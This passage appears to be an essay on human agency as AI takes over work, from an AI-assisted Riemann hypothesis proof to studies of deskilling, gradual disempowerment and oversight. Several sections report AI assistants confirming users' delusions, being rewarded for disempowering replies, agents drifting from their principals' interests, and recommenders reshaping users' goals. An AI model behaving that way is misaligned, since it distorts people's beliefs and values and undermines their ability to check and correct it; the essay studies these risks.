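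Buzzard wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field, even after AI overtook one of his own projects. He had been working to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (FLT) into Lean, and his previous post on Xena was titled *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it*. He may still have wanted to finish the job himself, but people can evidently be beaten to a goal and still be excited about their field's future.

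Some of the sadness mathematicians feel has nothing to do with who found the proof. Alpöge had a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis than any other person we know of, and he still wrote of losing "a principal guiding light". Yates compares its proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has disappeared. Both would have had reason to feel this if somebody had proved the hypothesis without AI, because nobody can still hope to be the first to solve it. AI makes the loss worse because it may solve the other famous problems too. After a human proof, mathematicians could move to another of these problems and expect it to stay unsolved for a while.

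### People who wanted people to find it

A mathematician can also want human beings to prove theorems without needing to prove them personally. A proof by a stranger in another country would meet this goal, but a proof by an AI would not. The goal is like the football supporter's, which requires her team to win but doesn't require her to play.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which Buzzard describes, wants to protect mathematics as a human activity. Its members promise not to publish work generated by AI, and some promise not to use AI in their research at all. Buzzard says that some members are motivated by worry about mathematics, and others by worry about what AI is doing to the planet or might do to humanity. Membership is therefore only weak evidence of what a member wants from a theorem.

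The mathematician Terence Tao has expressed a similar attachment to human discovery. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying there was "something romantic" about the heroic age, when someone like Andrew Wiles could work alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Tao was describing Wiles's role rather than his own. He thinks that exciting things are now possible but that some things are being lost.

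How much is lost depends on what the community wanted. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof, written without AI, of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If Masullo or somebody else repairs it, it will satisfy people who wanted a human proof, but not those who wanted humans to find a proof first.

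### Nobody can do another person's understanding

Mathematicians used to have little reason to say whether they wanted an answer or an explanation, because whoever found a proof could usually explain it. AI can now give them an answer without an explanation. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying soon afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

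Buzzard reports a smaller-scale example from the mathematician Peter Scholze. It involves elliptic curves, equations of a certain kind whose rank roughly measures how plentiful their solutions in fractions are. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they explained geometrically how it arose. Newer curves of ranks 30 and 31 broke that record but came with only their equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

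Some people suspect mathematicians of changing their goals after losing to AI. Buzzard admits that a few years ago many mathematicians would have agreed that the biggest prizes went to whoever proved the hardest theorems. Now they often say that the prizes reward understanding. He thinks the suspicion is unfair because experts have long known that the best proofs bring new understanding, and William Thurston made the case for understanding in a well-known 1994 essay. The essay shows that this goal is older than the AI proofs. But it doesn't show how much each mathematician cared about understanding compared with being first, and some may not have known until they had to choose.

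De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand. By their definition, 17 million lines of code that nobody understands are not yet a proof. This is a dispute about a word, and settling it would not change which goals have been met. People who wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true now know, but those who wanted to understand why it is true still don't.

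Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and the reader might still not see the main idea. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

AI can make it easier to understand a proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the proof, written with three AI systems. The first version had 164 pages and the second, a day later, had 265. It doesn't yet explain everything, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. An AI system can deliver the guide to a thousand mathematicians at once, but even if the guide were perfect, each of them would have to work through it to understand the proof. As with speaking Italian, some may only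 want to end up understanding it, while others want to have worked it out.

Sometimes a mathematician's goal is only that somebody understands a proof. A group of senior mathematicians that advises on AI asked AI companies to help pay for work to develop human understanding of the companies' results. A member of that group could see this goal met without studying most of the proofs. But a number theorist who has wondered about the primes since school probably wants to understand them personally, so a colleague's understanding wouldn't be enough.

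Tao has proposed that mathematicians put less emphasis on being the first to prove something and more on what he calls digesting proofs, which includes explaining and checking them and finding the right proof to replace the first one. This would give people plenty to do at the moment. But AI systems can also digest proofs for others. Moshkovitz was already using one to gather claims scattered across OpenAI's paper. If they become better at it than people are, someone who wants to be the first to explain a theorem will be in the same position as someone who wanted to be the first to prove it.

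Understanding a theorem oneself is a more secure goal than being the first to prove it, which only one person or group can achieve. Any number of people can come to understand the Riemann hypothesis, including people not yet born, without preventing others from doing the same.

### Whether mathematicians can speak for other people

Mathematicians are an unusual group to ask about this. They trained for years to do something difficult that they could have read about instead, so people who care only about answers are less likely to become mathematicians. Their careers also depend on finding proofs. Most of those who wrote about the events of 2026 did so within days or weeks because they had strong feelings, so their posts don't show how many colleagues were quietly pleased or didn't much mind.

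Also, few people outside mathematics were waiting for these results. Yates says that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will not change many people's lives, although it may have uses that nobody can foresee. Mathematicians can therefore reasonably care more about finding a proof themselves than about having it a few years sooner, but the same attitude towards a cancer drug would be strange. One reader replied to Aaronson's post that the Riemann hypothesis "ain't going to pay the bills", and asked for treatments for diseases and a workable fusion reactor.

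Mathematicians' grief is a reasonable guide to how novelists, cabinetmakers and chess players might feel, since many of them also chose their work because they love doing it, but not to what people want from medicine, plumbing or famine relief. The gladness some mathematicians feel at getting an answer from a machine is better evidence about other people, because those less attached to the work should find it easier to be glad.

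The biologist is somewhere in between. Like Moshkovitz, she spent much of her career on one problem, and she may have loved the work for its own sake. A mathematician can wish a conjecture had stayed open for another ten years without wishing harm on anybody, but the biologist can't wish the same about the disease, because people were ill with it while she worked.

Mathematicians also have ordinary goals. A couple of days before the Riemann proof, Moshkovitz told Aaronson that water was still leaking in their house. He replied that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months. She said, "We should still fix the leak." She would presumably have been happy for a plumber to fix it.

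## Whether goals go on being met when people stop taking part

Moshkovitz could leave the leak to a plumber because she knew what she wanted and could see afterwards whether the water had stopped. Similarly, the earlier comparisons between people and AI systems assumed a fixed goal and a system with a known chance of meeting it. But over ten or twenty years, goals change and systems go wrong, and someone who has stopped taking part may not notice.

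So besides being worth something in itself, taking part might protect the result. These two reasons are independent. A woman who doesn't want to manage her own savings still has a reason to read the statements if that is how mistakes are found. If someone else would catch the mistakes just as well, she no longer has that reason, but any value she finds in doing it herself remains.

Suppose the village hall committee is so pleased with the roof appeal that it lets the AI agent run the hall. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent starts doing something the village would not want, such as renting the hall to the highest bidder every evening, and it carries on until somebody corrects it. If nobody checks, the chance that something is wrong after twenty years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A yearly check by the committee makes this chance much lower.

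| Chance that a check catches and fixes a problem | Chance that something is wrong just after the twentieth check |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 0.5% |

In a single task with a good backup, a person's effort may add very little. In the table's example, even a careless check more than halves the risk, because a mistake that nobody catches lasts for years. But an auditor from the next town, or a second AI system, would protect the hall just as well if it caught as many problems. To show that people should take part in meeting their own goals, the argument needs something they can contribute that a substitute can't.

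### Finding out what one wants

Pursuing a goal may teach people about the goal itself. Suppose a man knocks on doors to raise £40,000 for a roof, and keeps hearing that old people in the village have nowhere to eat lunch. He comes to want a kitchen more than the roof. If an AI agent had raised the same amount for him, he would still have wanted only the roof. He would have had realized success with a goal he would have dropped if he had pursued it himself.

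In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of values, meaning the principles that guide a person across many situations rather than passing wishes. They describe values as "something that each person must discover for themselves". They think an AI system risks disempowering a person when it substitutes its own value judgements for that person's, however good its intentions.

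The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent AI-written messages to relatives or romantic partners and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They seem to have learned how much they cared about using their own words only after sending the messages. But this means people can also discover what they value by delegating something and disliking the result.

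AI might also be better than trial and error at finding out what people want. Trial and error is slow, and some trials take most of a career. A woman who trains as a surgeon to find out whether she wants to be one may be thirty-five before she knows. The agent that wrote to 900 past members could have asked each of them what the hall was for, and would have heard about the lunches from more people than the man could visit. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support human agency, rewards assistants for asking clarifying questions because the answers help them act as the user intends.

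This is a good reply when people can recognize what they want on sight. The committee could look at drawings of a kitchen and a new stage and say which they preferred. The reply is weaker when people come to like something only through practice, since a beginner can't find out from a questionnaire whether she will love the cello in her fifth year. People who answer questions about their goals are also still taking part in choosing them. An agent that asked once and then ran the hall for twenty years would be relying on an old answer.

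### Noticing that a result is wrong

People leave things out of instructions even when they know what they want. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that act together with their users, describes how an assistant can finish a task and still fail its user, for example by hiding an important trade-off or making a decision hard to reverse. A treasurer who takes the bookings himself knows that he turned away the toddlers' group to make room for a sales conference, but if an agent takes them, he may see only that income has risen.

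The problem can grow when agents pass work to other agents. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, defines the gap between a delegate's objective and the interests of the person it acts for as

*D* = *U* − *W*,

where *U* is how highly the delegate scores a result and *W* is how good the result is for the person, measured on the same scale. Along a chain of delegates, the final gap is the sum of the changes at each link. Say that the sales conference is worth 2 to the treasurer. The agent running the hall scores it at 3 because it gives income a little too much weight, and the booking agent it employs scores it at 7 because it counts nothing else. The final gap is 1 + 4 = 5. Gaps can also cancel out, but nobody can tell whether they have without knowing *W*, and the treasurer, who knows it best, has stopped looking.

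Sharma and colleagues offer the best evidence of how often people miss such problems. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. On their definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- the person's value judgements are not authentic, or
- the person's actions do not fit the person's values.

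A transcript rarely reveals a user's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The potential counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. Claude did the rating, and in a test more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

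| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that the user had made inauthentic value judgements | None found |

These rates are low, but they probably underestimate actual harm, because the researchers could count a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

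Many of the people who had sent messages against their own values noticed and regretted it, but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs did not notice, even though some had ended relationships or lost money. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. The share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistant, its users, or the mix of users who left ratings had changed.

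Users with distorted beliefs in this study were often very active, asking for confirmation and then building on it, so this was not a study of people who had stopped taking part. Taking part helps people notice a mistake only if it exposes them to something that could prove them wrong, as the man's conversations with his neighbours about lunch did. A user who talks only to an agreeable assistant can work hard for months without encountering anything like that.

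People have also relied for centuries on experts whose work they can't check. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but doctors train in ethics, and the patient can usually tell whether she is getting better. Taking part earlier adds little protection when the result is easy to judge afterwards, as it also is with roofs and drains. But it is harder to notice something that never happened, such as the lunch club the village might have had.

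Having a person check an AI's work can also fail to help, or make the result worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI to make diagnoses. Doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even doctors trained to use AI followed bad advice. In one trial on written cases, doctors scored 76% with help from GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so patients like those in the cases would have done better if the doctors had not taken part.

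In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists used AI to decide how to read the scans. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The result did not get worse when the radiologists did less of the work, though they still took part.

### Keeping the skills to take over

People who notice a problem also need to be able to fix it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, explains how a skill can fade even though each decision to delegate is reasonable. It makes sense each year for the hall's treasurer to let the agent do the accounts, but after ten years he may be unable to follow them. His yearly check might then catch 10% of problems instead of 80%.

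Many lost skills don't matter. Sharma and colleagues don't consider somebody disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain GPS. The worrying losses are of skills people need to judge a result or take over when a system fails. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but made them worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

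Several recent experiments have tested what happens when people lose access to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans a series of fraction problems. For the first twelve, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the answer by typing a single word. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

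This comparison was not quite fair, because it excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. A second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone's ability before offering help. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

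*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their scores with AI help overestimated how well they would do alone. A record of good work done with AI therefore doesn't show that a person could do it without AI, which matters to anyone relying on that person as a backup.

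Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't destroy an old skill, though. The people who worked alone got more practice, so these experiments mainly measure learning that AI users missed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) likewise says that a group of such studies do not by themselves establish lasting loss. It also describes an experiment in which high-school students who had unrestricted AI help with mathematics did worse afterwards on their own, but a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

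The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. But Margondai and colleagues note that the study had only nineteen doctors, and that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.

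A newer trial, in which a larger share of the doctors were still learning, found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

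| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had the AI. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, while those in the earlier study were still using it for other patients. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people go back to working alone. This is reassuring for a hospital that decides to stop using AI, but less so for one whose system fails suddenly, because its doctors would have to work without AI while still in the habit of using it. The evidence about doctors in that position is mixed. Budzyń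 and colleagues found a loss, but Pedersen and colleagues also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not decline after its introduction. That study lasted three years, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

Older technologies give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They hypothesize that AI may be different because it can also do the thinking that calculators left to the student.

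AI can also give people skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 37% described using AI to do work that had previously been beyond them. Some learned new skills in the process. Choudhuri also found that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developers have to judge it. Those who take on work beyond their old abilities may be badly placed to do so.

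Not everyone needs to keep every skill. A village needs only one person who can read accounts, and that person could live in the next village. So the protective argument is a reason for somebody to stay in practice, but not for most people to do their own accounts.

### Being needed

People can also lose influence over a result without losing skill. Suppose the hall used to depend on a caretaker to open it every morning. She could refuse to unlock the door if she disliked one of the committee's plans, so the committee asked her opinion first. Once the agent works the locks, the committee can forget to ask her, and the hall can become less like the one she wanted even if nobody wishes her harm.

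Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies:

1. Economies and governments broadly provide what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.
3. Economies and governments also depend on people's work and thought, so they can't neglect people's basic needs for long without breaking down.
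4. If AI systems do the work instead, this dependence ends. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike by people whose work nobody needs is no threat, and people without wages have less to spend.
5. What economies and governments provide may then drift away from what people want.

In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all work for their own reasons, without having to care whether she gets it, and because she has money to pay them. She has money mainly because she does useful work herself.

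If this is right, many goals that people seem to achieve without effort depend on their effort elsewhere. A nurse may want and get safe streets and cheap coffee without ever having done anything to bring them about. Her success is then realized but not instrumental. But she and millions of others can expect these things partly because hospitals, shops and tax offices need them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If that need ended, she could lose the safe streets or the cheap coffee.

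There is little evidence on whether people's goals go on being met when they stop taking part because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no society has ever run without depending on human labour. Pettit imagines a close case, in which a ruler gets his money from oil and his subjects' welfare depends on his mood. But being needed is not enough to protect people, since plantation owners needed slaves and treated them appallingly.

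It may not be necessary either. Pensioners and young children do no paid work, and many countries look after them fairly well. They have legal rights and relatives, and the pensioners have votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners and children live among workers who love them or expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios in which people gradually lose power, partly because they assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption in the meantime. If progress stopped while economies still needed many people, the argument for these scenarios would be much weaker.

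Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich because they own shares or receive payments from the government, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Many of their present goals would still be met, but they would find it harder to get anything different if they changed their minds.

This mechanism gives people no reason to do more things for themselves. A man who bakes his own bread when machines could bake it for him may love doing it, but he has no more bargaining power than his neighbour who buys a loaf. His protection comes from being needed by others, or from having a vote, property or a legal claim they can't ignore.

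### When the system that meets a goal also shaped it

All these mechanisms could leave a person with an unmet goal. A person's goals could also change until they match whatever a system provides. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) raised this worry early, in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Many researchers want AI systems to do what people intend, but Mitelut and colleagues point out that an AI system can be one of the causes of those intentions. A system that aims to satisfy people can look for better ways to give them what they want, or it can make their wants simpler and easier to predict, which may take less work.

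They measure a person's agency by the goals that remain open to them. Each goal gets a score for how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and how achievable it is, and the scores add up to a total:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₖ).

Suppose a woman could paint, sing in a choir or watch television dramas, and each goal scores 5, for a total of 15. Her assistant's suggestions raise the dramas to 14 and lower the other two to 1 each. The total is now 16, which would count as a gain in agency. To avoid this result, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the score of any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. If the factor is 0, the new total is 14, below the original 15, so the assistant has reduced her agency.

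They also simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four actions with the same average reward. When the value of each action drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI system that recommended the action it predicted the person would value most, and each recommendation slightly raised that action's value. Each increase was only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person ended up choosing one action almost every time.

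Such tiny nudges can matter because they all go the same way, while random changes tend to cancel out. After 10,000 random steps forwards or backwards, a walker is typically about 100 steps from the start. Adding a nudge of 1/200 of a step in the same direction each time would shift the walker by 50 steps.

The simulated person also received more reward than without the AI system, so the system would have counted as a success if judged only by satisfied preferences.

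The result follows largely from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated person is swayed a little by every recommendation, never gets bored, and has no friends who suggest other activities. When Mitelut and colleagues limited how far the system could change the value of an action, the other options remained. They partly accept the objection that AI can't rewrite basic needs such as food and sleep, but think most other goals are easier to change.

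Sharma and colleagues have since tested something close to the prediction. Companies train AI assistants partly with a *preference model*, which estimates which of several responses people would like best. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 prompts meant to invite disempowering responses, kept the 360 most likely to get them, and had Claude produce 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses a preference model rated highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. So this kind of training did not encourage disempowerment as strongly as Mitelut and colleagues feared, but it did not discourage it either.

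Suppose the woman's assistant has talked her out of painting. A year later she wants only to watch dramas, and it keeps finding her new ones. Whether this is realized agency success depends on her having watching dramas as an agency goal, which must be something she values on reflection. The assistant's influence does not settle this by itself. Parents, teachers and friends shape most of people's goals, and a boy who takes up chess at an AI tutor's suggestion can come to value the game on reflection.

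A better test is whether she would still endorse the goal if she knew how she came to have it. Suppose she learns that the assistant recommended dramas because they reliably earned a thumbs-up, and that her interest in painting faded as the assistant stopped mentioning exhibitions. If she still prefers the dramas, she has changed her mind, and the assistant is meeting a goal of hers. If she is dismayed, she wanted the dramas but they were never an agency goal, so she has enjoyed herself without any agency success. Perrier makes a similar distinction about welfare, arguing that satisfying a preference induced by someone else is not equivalent to satisfying one the person formed themselves.

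The test becomes unreliable if the assistant also shapes how she reflects. If she asks it whether she was right to give up painting and it warmly tells her she was, her endorsement is weak evidence that she was right. She would do better to ask the friend who used to paint with her, or to spend a few weekends painting and see whether she misses it. Taking part herself gives her some protection that is hard to hand over, because nobody else can do the painting that would show her whether she still loves it.

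For the same reason, a rising number of realized successes may be a bad sign. Suppose AI systems persuade a person to swap ten difficult goals, three of which were being met, for ten easy ones, and then meet them all. Her successes rise from three to ten, but she gets nothing she used to care about. She also lacks effective freedom, even though she gets exactly what she would choose. Effective freedom requires others to provide something because the person would choose it, but here she would choose it because they provide it.
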